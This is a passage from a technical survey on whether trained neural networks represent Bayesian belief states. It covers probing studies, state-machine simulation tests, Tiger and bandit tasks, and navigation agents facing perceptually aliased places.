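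Alver and Precup also argue that their hypothesis explains some known failures, such as the poor performance of recurrent agents when rewards are rare. A belief about the task would have little to update on in that case, but so would any memory that identifies tasks from their rewards. Later work by Kuo and colleagues has made the hypothesis harder to accept in its general form. They tested recurrent agents on tasks with exact posteriors, including noisy bandits and the Tiger task, and found that the agents can act near-optimally without learning a compact equivalent of the belief.

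*Echo of Bayes* (2025) returned to decoding, with the aim of recovering full distributions from the learned memories of recurrent networks. It used two partially observable environments where the experimenter, but not the agent, had access to the true state. In both, probes on the memory reconstructed belief distributions that closely matched the ground truth. This supports the claim that a posterior, and not only a best guess, is available in the memory. The paper's stronger hypothesis is that learned memories implement approximate Bayesian inference, but Hennig and colleagues' random networks show why a good reconstruction can't establish that by itself.

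### Networks trained to predict sequences

Some of the closest matches to exact posteriors come from networks that don't act but learn to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequence often comes from a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random and produces symbols, much like a POMDP without actions or rewards. If there are three hidden states, each posterior is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The posteriors after all possible sequences form a pattern that researchers call the belief geometry.

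In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences and found that a linear map could recover the posterior from the residual stream, the vector of activations passed from one layer to the next. A transformer doesn't carry a memory state forward as a recurrent network does, because its attention layers have direct access to all the earlier symbols. Simplex (2025), a research group continuing this work, reports that attention splits the Bayesian update into components and computes them in parallel. In a toy model, this account correctly predicted the attention patterns and the activations at several stages.

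Recurrent networks can learn the same geometry. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found it in LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks as well as in transformers, and compared the fit with a random network's. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that linear recurrent networks with a softmax readout, which turns scores into probabilities, can learn to predict almost as well as the exact filter. The trained networks also recovered compact representations of the hidden-state probabilities. This suggests that, at least for prediction, training can produce the kind of memory that Zhao and colleagues constructed by hand.

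There is a mathematical reason to expect the belief to be easier to find in a predictor. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, give a short proof that the probability of any future event F is linear in the belief if the policy is fixed:

Pr(F | η) = Σₛ b(s) v_F(s)

Here v_F(s) is the probability of the event starting from state s. Each event a network must predict fixes another weighted sum of the belief's probabilities, and enough different sums determine the whole belief. The networks of Hennig and colleagues had to match only one sum. An agent that only has to pick the best action may need even less information about the belief. A strong result for sequence prediction therefore doesn't carry over to agents trained on reward.

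### A hidden variable planted in text

Hidden Markov models produce artificial sequences controlled entirely by the hidden state. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used a more realistic setting. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token (a word or piece of a word). The directions formed a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a transformer from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, without labels for the active direction.

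Jerpelea could compute the exact posterior from the known transition probabilities and the probability of the first model writing each token under each direction. Even an ideal observer with this knowledge identified the active direction only 76.2% of the time, so there was uncertainty to represent. A linear probe on the best layer of the new transformer recovered the posterior with an R² of 0.49, and its top prediction was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight directions.

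The most useful comparison was with a transformer trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the same test documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. This network had learned to recognise the directions, but nothing in its training text indicated that they formed a ring. It could therefore use the evidence from each token, as a Bayes filter does, but not the right transition probabilities. This suggests that most of the score came from recognising the directions and that the ring accounted for about 0.08.

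That difference disappeared before the first change of direction in each document, where knowing the ring couldn't help. One would expect this of a network that had learned the transitions, and a comparison with random weights couldn't have shown it. But the effect is small, and the probe left about half of the variance in the posterior unexplained. Jerpelea's evidence is also correlational, since no experiment altered the decoded belief to see whether the predictions changed.

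### Poker records

Kamel and colleagues trained a transformer on over two million simulated hands of six-player poker and probed it for two quantities. One was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe identified the rank about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. But the rank depends only on the player's own cards and the shared cards, which are both in the input, so this result concerns a computation on visible cards rather than a belief about hidden ones.

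The other quantity was equity, the chance of winning, which they estimated by simulation while hiding the cards of all but one player. A nonlinear probe's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.59. Equity depends on unseen cards, but it is a single number, and many different distributions over the opponents' hands would give the same one. Good visible cards also raise it whatever the opponents hold, so a probe could achieve some correlation without the model having inferred anything from the betting. Kamel and colleagues report no untrained baseline to show how much training contributed. The information was also clearest in the earliest layers and faded in later ones, which fits a summary of the visible cards at least as well as a belief that the model goes on to use.

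The paper's own proof implies that a linear probe should have been able to read equity from the posterior if the model stored it in a linear form, but the reported result comes from a nonlinear probe. The correlation shows that the activations contain some information about the chance of winning, which is much less than a posterior over hidden hands. The model was trained to fill in missing entries in records of games between simulated players, not to play poker for a reward, so its training did not push it to bet according to its estimate of equity.

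## Whether memory updates the way a Bayes filter does

Most comparisons with exact posteriors match memory to belief one moment at a time, but a belief state must also change correctly with each new observation. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem remembers only the last two sounds it heard. After exactly two sounds, a probe can read the exact posterior probability that the tiger is on the left, which is 0.97 for "left, left" and 0.5 for "right, left". If the agent then hears the tiger on the left after "right, left", its belief should rise from 0.5 to 0.85. But its memory becomes "left, left", which the same probe reads as 0.97.

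Let ψ be a fixed map from memory to belief, such as a trained probe. With u for the network's update and f for the Bayes filter, the requirement is

ψ(u(h; a, o)) = f(ψ(h); a, o)

Updating the memory and then reading the belief should give the same result as reading the belief and then applying Bayes' rule. In mathematical terms, the map ψ from memory to belief should commute with the updates. If ψ returned the exact posterior after every history, this would hold automatically, because both results would equal the posterior after the longer history. The condition is worth testing because real probes are approximate and researchers check them on a limited set of histories.

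### Simulation between state machines

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, adapt a stricter comparison from theoretical computer science. They treat a recurrent network and an optimal agent as state machines, each with a starting state, a rule for updating its state and a rule for producing outputs. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions:

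- **Transitions:** for any sequence of inputs, φ turns the states that N passes through into states that M passes through on the same inputs.
- **Outputs:** for any state s of N and any input, N in state s gives the same output as M in state φ(s).

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Even in the Tiger task, a map between two agents' memories can be exact in only one direction. Suppose one agent records two hearings in order, as +1 for left and −1 for right, and another keeps only the posterior. The posterior can be computed exactly from the record, but a posterior of 0.5 could correspond to either (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). The guess with the lowest mean squared error is then (0, 0), which is wrong by 1 in each entry. The two hearings conflict 25.5% of the time, so the mean squared error in each entry is 0.255, about a quarter of its variance. The recording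 agent's memory is also never (0, 0), so the agent might not act sensibly in that state.

Neural networks have continuous states and too many possible histories to check, so Mikulik and colleagues use an approximate version. They run both machines on the same inputs and train a small network to serve as φ in each direction. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the mapped states and the other machine's actual states. The output dissimilarity is the divergence between the predictions before and after mapping or, in tasks with actions, the difference in reward.

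This version compares states at each step and never applies an update to a mapped state. The state dissimilarity from network to optimal agent is therefore just the error of a nonlinear probe. An error of zero would imply correct transitions on the tested histories, but the average error could be small even if updates go wrong in rare situations. Measuring the gap between the two sides of the equation for ψ would test the updates more directly.

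### Trained networks and optimal agents

Mikulik and colleagues used 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicts the next item in a sequence, such as the tosses of a coin whose bias changes from episode to episode. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Episodes last 20 steps, and the optimal agent's state needs only two to four numbers, such as the counts of heads and tails. The networks were LSTMs of width 32 for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM carries two vectors forward, so their memories held 64 and 512 numbers, far more than the optimal agent needs.

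After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. The optimal agent also simulated the network well, with low state and output dissimilarities in nearly every task. The reverse simulation was poorer, because mapping the optimal agent's state into the network's memory often changed the output noticeably.

Mikulik and colleagues think the networks distinguish between some histories that the optimal agent treats as equivalent. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since both contain two heads and one tail. The network may be in a different state after each sequence, in which case no function can map the optimal agent's states to the network's. The training objective doesn't reward the network for merging these states.

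Part of the output error may also come from the method. It places an optimal state in the network by setting the memory's values along the few directions in which it varies most and holding all the others at their averages. Those directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks' memory, depending on the task, but the remainder could still affect the output.

In the bandit tasks, the state dissimilarity was often no lower after training than before. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect, in which a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state and a flexible map can learn which counts go with each state. The output dissimilarity falls with training, but when the map runs from the network to the optimal agent, this adds little to the behavioural result. If the map finds the optimal agent's state, the output from that state is optimal,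 so the comparison only tests whether the network behaves optimally. A network that kept a full record of its history and acted well could therefore score well on both measures in this direction.

### Equal returns from different memories

Kuo and colleagues extended the test to tasks in which the hidden state changes or the agent must gather information. They used fixed and changing bandits, as well as fixed and dynamic Tiger tasks in which what the agent hears is accurate 80% or 70% of the time. They also used an "oracle" bandit, in which one lever reveals which other lever gives the best reward, and a task in which a cart must find a hidden goal from noisy rewards.

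They compared two kinds of agent, both with a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units, depending on the task. In the reward-only agent, all layers learn from reward. In the predictive agent, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network learns to choose actions from the bottleneck's output. The bottleneck encodes a probability distribution, and training penalizes large changes in that distribution from one step to the next.

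In the four tasks below, both agents came close to the optimal return. The numbers are state dissimilarities for the bottleneck, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Memory to belief, reward-only | Memory to belief, predictive | Belief to memory, reward-only | Belief to memory, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Fixed Tiger, 80% accurate | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
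| Fixed Tiger, 70% accurate | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accurate | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |

Agents with equal returns can therefore have different representations. In the bandit, the belief is easier to decode from the predictive agent's bottleneck than from the reward-only agent's, and the predictive agent's bottleneck is also easier to predict from the belief. In the Tiger tasks, the predictive agent keeps only the second advantage. The belief is at least as easy to decode from the reward-only agent's bottleneck, but that bottleneck also varies in ways that the belief doesn't determine. An ordinary probing study of the Tiger agents would have missed this difference because it would only have tested how well the belief can be decoded.

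However, these agents carry their memory forward in the recurrent layer, not the bottleneck, and the error in mapping from belief to recurrent memory stayed large for both agents. In the two-armed bandit, it was even larger for the predictive agent (21.4) than for the other agent (11.4). Learning to predict gave the policy a compact, belief-like input, but it didn't make the recurrent memory equivalent to the belief.

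When Kuo and colleagues removed the penalty, the bottleneck matched the belief less well in most tasks, especially the oracle bandit. Training the recurrent layer on the reward signal as well helped slightly in the two-armed bandit but not consistently elsewhere. The reward-only agent's bottleneck was just as narrow, so narrowness alone can't explain the difference. Kuo and colleagues attribute most of it to learning to predict.

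They also argue that better representations generalise better. They took agents trained on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accurate hearings and tested them, without further training, on a version with 80% accurate hearings. The predictive agents averaged a return of −15.9 and the reward-only agents −25.6. But the original task was the only Tiger task where the predictive agents alone had come close to the optimal return. The reward-only agents therefore started with a worse policy, which could account for some or all of the gap.

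Good transfer also doesn't show that the agent's beliefs were correct in the new task. After two hearings on the left, a filter that still assumed 70% accuracy would give 0.82, whereas the correct posterior is 0.92. An agent with the old filter might simply listen more often than necessary, at a penalty of 1 each time. In a second transfer test, on the oracle bandit, the predictive agents learned the new version faster when the best lever came from a set that had never contained it in training.

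### Whether a belief state must be minimal

Kuo and colleagues count a memory as equivalent to the belief only if each can be mapped to the other. That is a reasonable definition of equivalence, but it is too strict as a test of whether an agent has a belief. An agent that tracks the posterior and also remembers the order of what it heard would fail this test, even though it has all the information in the posterior.

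An agent may need the extra information. In a Tiger task that ends after a fixed number of actions, the best action depends on both the belief and the number of actions left, so an optimal agent must track both. A map from the belief alone cannot recover the number of actions left, so the two-way test would penalise the agent for tracking it. Researchers could add this number to the optimal agent's state in the comparison, but they would have to know in advance everything else that a good agent might remember.

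In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) require only a map from a machine's states to beliefs that update by Bayes' rule under a model of how the hidden state changes and produces inputs. Their examples include a machine that counts +1 and −1 inputs separately and another that keeps only the difference between the counts. The second machine can be read as inferring which of two sources produces its inputs, where one source gives +1 with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%. The first machine can be read the same way, because subtracting its counts gives the second machine's state at every step. Its extra information makes it fail the two-way test against the second machine but does not affect the inference.

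The same separate counts can also be read as inference about a coin whose bias could have any value. After two inputs of +1 and one of −1, the probability that the next input is +1 is 0.60 if every bias was equally likely at the start, but 0.625 with the two possible sources. Both readings update consistently, so we can't tell which is right from the machine's internal dynamics. Likewise, the lead in the fixed Tiger task updates correctly however accurate the hearings are, but the probability it stands for depends on that accuracy. Correct updating alone therefore doesn't establish that the agent holds the true posterior. We have to choose the model based on the task or how the agent acts.

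The main objection to a one-way map is that a complete record of the history also passes the test. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) points out that any sufficient statistic carries a posterior that can be updated recursively, and a complete record is always sufficient. The map ψ can run the Bayes filter over the whole record, and the result will commute with every update. But then ψ does all the inference, and the agent has only stored its inputs. A record can also support good behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues trained feed-forward agents that received a window of past steps, and in some tasks agents with a window as long as the episode performed almost as well as the LSTM.

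Some one-way standards are even more lenient. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief as a set of states that the environment might be in, without probabilities. To represent forgetting, the set may grow after each update to include states that the evidence has ruled out. This sensibly allows an agent to forget the tiger's sex once it no longer matters, but it also allows a doorstop, which has only one state, to have a belief that never changes. The paper accepts the doorstop as a trivial case and adds that an observer needn't take this reading seriously. In the Tiger task, a memory that always meant "the tiger is behind one of the doors" would also meet this standard.

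Requiring the exact posterior under the task's true model rules out the constant memory but not the complete record. Requiring minimal memory as well would rule out the record, but also the agent that usefully tracks time. It is better to allow redundant memory and limit how much of the inference ψ can do.

Minimality still has a practical benefit. If two histories lead to the same memory state, whatever the policy learns after one also applies to the other, whereas with separate states it may have to learn the same response twice. This is a good reason to want compact memory and to measure compactness separately, but a belief can be correct without being compact.

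### How powerful the map may be

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by changing the network's internal states and checking whether its outputs change as the algorithm predicts. They prove that if maps can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states, which also makes a complete record possible. In one experiment, their maps achieved a perfect score on language models with random weights, in a task of choosing the right person's name to complete a sentence.

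The same concern applies to the maps that Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues used, which had three hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, although the theorem isn't about recurrent filters. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that powerful maps can recover beliefs from untrained memory. Using a linear map would help, but it can still compute the log odds in the fixed Tiger task from a plain list of what the agent heard. Reporting the error for maps of several sizes, on both trained and untrained networks, would be more informative. Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for a perfect match in the name task fell during training, which a single powerful map would have missed.

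Testing the map on longer episodes could help distinguish a running belief from a list of observations. Researchers could fit ψ on Tiger histories of up to ten hearings, freeze it, and apply it to histories of twenty. The map should still work if the memory keeps a running total, but not if it stores each hearing in separate activations, because the map wasn't fitted to the later ones. The longer histories should have leads similar to those in the shorter ones. Otherwise, the map might fail only because the total is outside the range it was trained on. Mikulik and colleagues didn't report testing frozen maps on longer episodes, but they found that networks trained on 20 steps still behaved well in examples with 30, which suggests that the networks weren't relying on a separate slot for each step.

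### Which histories to test

In the prediction tasks, the network's outputs don't affect what it observes, so researchers can choose any test sequences. In tasks with actions, the histories depend on which agent acts. Mikulik and colleagues used the trained network's actions for the bandits. Kuo and colleagues used the optimal agent's actions, which they consider a more stringent test because it evaluates the network on the histories that optimal behaviour produces.

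Neither choice covers histories that a competent agent avoids. The five-value Tiger counter would pass on the optimal agent's histories but fail if an experimenter made the agent keep listening. That failure would refute a claim that the memory follows the Bayes filter after every history, but it wouldn't affect a claim about control under the optimal policy.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests sequence-generating models on deliberately chosen pairs of histories. Its compression test takes pairs that lead to the same underlying state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Its distinction test takes pairs that lead to different states and checks whether the model recovers the continuations that tell them apart. Both tests compare continuations, so two histories can count as merged even if the model's internal states after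 them differ.

For a Tiger agent in a task with no fixed end, "left" and "left, right, left" would make a good pair for the compression test. The posterior is 0.85 after both, so the agent should act the same way after each, and keep doing so if the same further hearings follow both. For the distinction test, "left, left" and "right, left, left" would reveal an agent that remembers only the last two hearings, because such an agent has to act the same way after both.

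## Position uncertainty when places look alike

In navigation, two different histories often end in the same view. Researchers use the term perceptual aliasing when different places produce the same observation, as the floors of a hotel do. Aliasing leads to beliefs with several peaks because the correction step of the Bayes filter multiplies the probabilities of places that look the same by the same factor, so the view alone can't favour one of them over the others.

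Take a corridor of ten cells with identical doors at cells 2 and 8. An agent that could be anywhere sees a door. The eight cells without doors drop to zero, and the filter rescales the other two to one half each. Now suppose a decoder must report a single number x and learns to minimise the squared error. Its expected error is

½(x − 2)² + ½(x − 8)²

which is lowest at x = 5. The error there is 9, compared with 18 for naming either door. But cell 5 has no door, so the decoder reports a place where the agent cannot be.

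The two peaks also move with the agent. After two steps to the right, the belief is half on cell 4 and half on cell 10. A third step distinguishes the two, because only an agent in cell 10 would hit the end wall. A memory that kept only the average position would put the agent in cell 8 after the third step, which is wrong in both cases.

### Readouts that can show several peaks

Adding an error bar to the average doesn't help much. In the corridor, seeing a door rules out eight of the ten cells and cuts the entropy of the belief from 3.32 bits to 1 bit, but it raises the variance from 8.25 to 9. The error bar therefore gets wider even though the agent has narrowed down where it could be.

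A grid classifier avoids this problem by assigning a probability to every cell, so it can assign one half to each door. Its precision depends on the size of the cells. A mixture readout gives the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves, but someone has to choose the maximum number of curves in advance. A particle readout produces a set of possible positions, with about half of them at each door.

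Mirowski and colleagues faced a similar choice when they trained their maze agents to predict depth as an extra task. They noted that squared error assumes a distribution with one peak, and also tried sorting depths into eight bands. The agents trained with bands earned more reward. Single-point readouts are still used for position, as in *Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025), where a separate network turns a robot's latent state into one pair of coordinates.

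A grid can also be ambiguous if it treats each cell as a separate yes-or-no question. If an object is equally likely to be in either of two cells, the grid would show one half in both. It would show the same values if the object were equally likely to fill both cells or neither. A classifier whose probabilities must sum to one doesn't have this ambiguity.

### Computing the reference posterior

Robotics has standard methods for computing these beliefs. If the map is known and small, a program can run the Bayes filter over every cell. For a larger known map, it can use a particle filter. At each step, the filter moves every particle by the measured movement plus random noise, weights it by how well the sensor reading fits its place on the map, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. If the map is unknown, the program has to infer the positions of the robot and the landmarks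 together, a problem called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM.

A particle filter can lose a plausible position by chance. Suppose 100 particles are evenly split between two places and no new evidence favours either. In the simplest version of the filter, each redraw of the particles typically shifts the split by about 5 percentage points, and after enough redraws all the particles end up in one place. Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016) found in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* that even a filter with 10,000 particles, when it had to work out which of 100 arenas it was in, sometimes settled on one too early, and not always the right one. A mismatch between a network and its reference filter may therefore come from an error in the filter. Repeating the calculation with more particles is a simple way to check.

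### Decoded beliefs without a task

Guo and colleagues used grid classifiers, so their readouts could peak at several positions at once. They trained recurrent networks in three ways: to predict the next video frame, to distinguish the true future observation from a randomly chosen one (a contrastive method), and to make the same distinction when also given the actions taken in between. The data came from a random policy with no reward, and the networks never had to choose an action.

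The simplest environment was a square gridworld in which the agent saw only the five-by-five block of cells around it. At first the view was uninformative, and the decoded belief narrowed only as the agent's movements ruled out cells. For instance, if the agent had started close to a wall and walked towards it, it would already have seen the wall. At step 32 the top wall came into view, and the belief shrank at once to three neighbouring states, then took another 20 steps to settle on one. A Bayes filter would behave this way, but the evidence is a single illustrated episode with no exact posterior for comparison.

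In the nearly symmetrical room, the pulses of light could have ruled out the mirror-image positions, but so could other information. The researchers also gave the classifier the agent's starting cell and direction to break the symmetry. An observer who knew where it started and which way it faced, and had tracked its own movements, could usually have told the two positions apart without the light.

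The two parallel hallways were a fairer test because the classifier didn't receive the starting position. With all three training methods, the belief was split between the two hallways until the agent could see out of the exit, and then it settled on the correct one.

In the last experiment, each episode placed two different objects at random in a small room. In one version, nothing happened when the agent touched them, and the decoder could locate an object only while it was in view. In the other version, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, which changed what it saw next. The decoder could then still locate the objects after the agent had turned away. For the contrastive method with actions, the decoder's loss was 0.086 with teleporting objects and 0.164 with inert ones. When the agent had seen only one object, the decoded map for the other also excluded some of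 the places where the agent had looked and not found it.

A posterior over the whole room would include objects whether or not their positions affected future observations. These memories kept only the positions that did. Similarly, the reward-trained networks of Lambrechts and colleagues lost information about variables that didn't affect reward.

How far ahead a network has to predict also matters. In the nearly symmetrical room, the loss for position was 2.01 when the contrastive method without actions predicted one step ahead and 0.48 when it predicted up to 30. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, offer an explanation. The last few frames almost determine the next one, so a network can predict it well without remembering much, whereas the distant future depends more on the overall layout.

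Gregor and colleagues tested how well an agent's position and a top-down map could be decoded from its hidden state in a simulated city with randomly placed buildings, using data from a hand-written policy that walked between random locations. Predicting further ahead made both easier to decode, up to a point. The contrastive loss gave the best positions but poor maps, perhaps because a network can distinguish one moment from another by tracking its location closely, without encoding where the buildings are. A model that generated whole future frames gave the best maps.

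The researchers define a belief state as any vector that suffices to predict future observations, so a complete recording of past observations would qualify. One of their agents had such a recording, a memory that stored every past vector in its own slot, but the maps decoded from it were worse than those from a memory that merged new information into old. They suspect that the information was there but hard to extract, and conclude that they want a representation that is more compact and easier to access. Their main results measure the accuracy of the decoded positions and maps, so they don't show whether the memory represented appropriate uncertainty about the parts of the city that the agent had not yet seen.

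### What a fifty-fifty readout shows

The probe's hallway prediction matches the posterior, but it would also have matched if the network's memory had stored nothing about the hallways, because the probe would then have predicted the base rate of one half. The later shift to the correct hallway doesn't require memory either, because by then the current frame showed which hallway the agent was in.

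Suppose instead that the agent sees a sign naming its hallway before it enters, but in only half of the episodes. The researcher probes the memory later, at a point where the view is the same in every episode. The table gives the probability that the best probe would assign to the correct hallway or, if the agent has guessed, to the hallway stored in memory.

| What the memory keeps | After a sign | Without a sign | Average log loss (bits) |
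|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hallway | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "Left" or "right", guessing if there was no sign | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| "Left", "right" or "unknown" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probe is calibrated in every row. Only the last memory distinguishes an ambiguous situation from a resolved one, and testing only episodes without a sign would not reveal how it differs from the first memory. With the second memory, the agent always has a definite opinion about its position. The probe's output is 0.75 only because half of those opinions are well founded and half are guesses.

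Even the agent's last memory might not be enough to identify its location later. In the two-door corridor, hitting the wall helps the agent only if it remembers how far it has walked since the door. A better experiment would test directly for cues that are informative only when combined with a memory. For example, each hallway could have a red or blue lamp near the start and a sign further along showing which colour marks the left hallway. If every combination is equally common, the agent can identify the hallway only by combining the sign with its memory of the lamp.

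The experimenter would vary where the sign appears. In some episodes the agent would pass the sign before a blank middle stretch, in others after it, and in the rest the sign would be empty. The agent's actions and views along the middle stretch would be the same in all three cases. On that stretch, a memory that tracked the posterior should give the correct hallway a probability of 1 if the agent had already passed the sign and 0.5 otherwise. The 0.5 should rise to 1 after a late sign but stay the same after an empty one. If the agent had forgotten the lamp, the late sign would have no effect.

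In this design, the answer depends on whether the lamp and the sign match, which a weighted sum of the two can't capture. A linear probe on the raw observations, coded as +1 and −1, would therefore stay at 0.5. If the same kind of probe succeeded on the memory and failed on an untrained network, training would have taught the network to combine the cues. Making the signs right only 85% of the time would test whether the memory also tracks degrees of belief.

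### Networks that face identical landmarks

Kanitscheider and Fiete trained an LSTM with 256 units on a similar problem. A simulated rat moved at random in a polygonal arena, starting from an unknown position. It sensed its own motion with some noise, and when it touched a wall, it sensed only its distance and angle from the wall. Many points along the boundary could produce the same wall reading. The network learned to output the rat's coordinates from the sequence of inputs.

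After about five contacts, the network's error had fallen sharply, and over the whole trial it matched that of a particle filter with 1,000 particles and an exact map of the arena. The filter's posteriors were often curved or had several peaks. An algorithm that used the same inputs and map but carried forward only one estimate of position did much worse, and its error grew over time. A network that remembered only its best guess would probably have had the same problem, so the network's lower error is good evidence that its memory kept the information needed to resolve ambiguities later.

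The network's output can't show this, because training minimised squared error, which favoured the average position even when that lay between two peaks. Kanitscheider and Fiete therefore looked at the hidden units and found that a linear regression could predict the variances and covariance of the filter's posterior, so the memory reflects how spread out the posterior is. But as the two-door corridor shows, you can't tell from a variance how many peaks there are.

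*Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex* (Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing the peaks themselves. The task used a circular arena with two identical landmarks, which were visible only from close up and always the same distance apart. After seeing one landmark, an ideal observer could be in either of two positions. After seeing the second, the observer can tell which is which from the direction and distance travelled between them.

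A recurrent network with 128 hidden units learned a one-dimensional version of this task and did as well as a nearly optimal particle filter. Each output unit preferred a particular location. Together, the output units showed two separate bumps of activity after the first landmark and one after the second. The same visual input led to different hidden activity depending on what had come before. When the researchers told the network which landmark it was seeing, the state with two bumps never appeared. This control is valuable because it removes only the ambiguity.

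The network thus distinguished ambiguous from resolved situations and kept the cue that would settle the ambiguity. Its memory need not have contained a list of two places to do this. For someone who knows the corridor, the single fact "two steps to the right of a door" is equivalent to a belief split between cells 4 and 10. Voigts and colleagues found signs of such a code. Between the two landmarks, the hidden units mainly tracked position relative to the landmark just seen, and after the second they tracked position in the arena. Like the count in the Tiger task, a compact record of this kind can be equivalent to the posterior.

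They also trained mice on the full task and recorded from the retrosplenial cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. In 133 trials, the mice arrived with different histories but moved in closely matched ways and saw the same thing when the second landmark appeared. Their neural activity differed depending on which landmark it turned out to be. The hallway experiments lacked this kind of matched comparison. However, both artificial networks learned to localise themselves along random trajectories rather than paths they chose, so the results show that recurrent memory can hold this kind of belief, but not whether training on reward would produce it.

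### Navigators trained on reward

Mirowski and colleagues trained agents with reward in mazes where the agents were relocated to a random starting point each time they reached a goal. The entropy of the decoded position jumped after each relocation and then fell as the agent looked around. An ideal observer would show the same pattern, but so would an agent whose memory of its position was out of date, because the probe had learned to make less certain predictions when that memory was unreliable.

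One maze experiment shows that a probe's output can be spread over several positions for reasons unrelated to the agent's uncertainty. The maze was shaped like the letter I, with almost identical branches at opposite ends and a goal hidden in one of four arms. The probe identified the position of a simple recurrent agent 87.8% of the time, but that of a more elaborate agent only 68.5%. Yet the elaborate agent scored higher, 252 points to 203, and could go straight back to the correct branch after finding the goal once.

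Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the agent's policy was as symmetrical as the maze. The route to one arm uses the same sequence of turns as the route to the diagonally opposite arm, and the elaborate agent's memory represented the two trips similarly. The probe did not read that agent's other recurrent layer, which may have supplied the missing information about the goal. A readout from one layer that is split between two positions is therefore weak evidence that the agent as a whole was unsure.

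Researchers who study trained navigators often look for spatial structure rather than position uncertainty. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports ring-like patterns in the memory of an agent that solves random mazes, which suggest that it encodes space. These patterns don't show how the agent would represent uncertainty about which of two places it is in.

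Wijmans and colleagues tested blind agents on reaching a given point in unfamiliar houses. The agents succeeded 95.1% of the time, although their routes were far from the shortest. Agents without memory almost always failed. To measure how far back the memory reached, the researchers rebuilt it at each step from only a window of recent observations. Success kept improving until the window covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This may overstate how much memory the task needs, because agents trained with a short window did better with it than the original agents did. But even agents trained with 256 steps, the longest window the researchers could feasibly train with, did worse than the original agents with their full memory.

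A decoder could also draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. It predicted which areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path were open, and its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% (the shared area divided by the combined area). The overlap was 12.5% when the decoder used an untrained agent's memory. The decoder often added a second wall parallel to one that the agent had followed, as if the agent had been in a corridor. Some of the detail in the plans came from the decoder, which had learned what houses look like, and not from the agent's memory.

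These results mostly concern point estimates. Similar-looking places couldn't make the agent's own position ambiguous, because a noise-free sensor gave that position at every step. Another decoder recovered where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, against 3.2 metres by chance, but it returned a single set of coordinates with no measure of uncertainty. The floor-plan decoder computed a probability for each spot. However, its training objective gave extra weight to difficult spots and blocked spots, which pulls the outputs away from the true probabilities, and the researchers scored the plans by overlap rather than calibration.

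The evidence for maps is also weaker for agents that can see. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the test on agents with a depth camera, the decoded plans overlapped with the true ones by 40.1% for the trained agent and 42.9% for an untrained one. On a different score, which weighted open and blocked areas equally, the trained agent got 61.8% and the untrained one 53.1%. Without the untrained agent's result, the 40.1% would have looked like an improvement on the blind agents.

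## Built-in belief modules and ordinary recurrent memory

Wijmans and colleagues left it to training to decide what their navigators' memory contained. Other researchers build a belief into the agent, for example by giving its policy the output of a Bayes filter. Such an agent seems to have a belief by construction, which would make probing unnecessary. But Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, distinguish the posterior under a model θ of the task,

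b_θ(s) = p_θ(s | η)

from the true posterior, which is the special case where θ contains the task's real probabilities. A filter computes the posterior under its own model. Agents usually have to learn that model, so the design alone doesn't show that the result matches an ideal observer's belief.

### A Bayes filter inside the network

Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, built a network whose memory is a grid of probabilities, one for each cell of a map. It receives the map, the goal and a starting belief. At each step, it does three things:

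1. It moves probability from each cell to neighbouring cells, using learned weights for the last action. This is the prediction step.
2. It estimates from the map how probable the new observation is in each cell, multiplies the belief by these estimates and rescales. This is the correction step.
3. It computes the value of each action in each cell, as if the agent could see where it was, and averages these values using the belief as weights.

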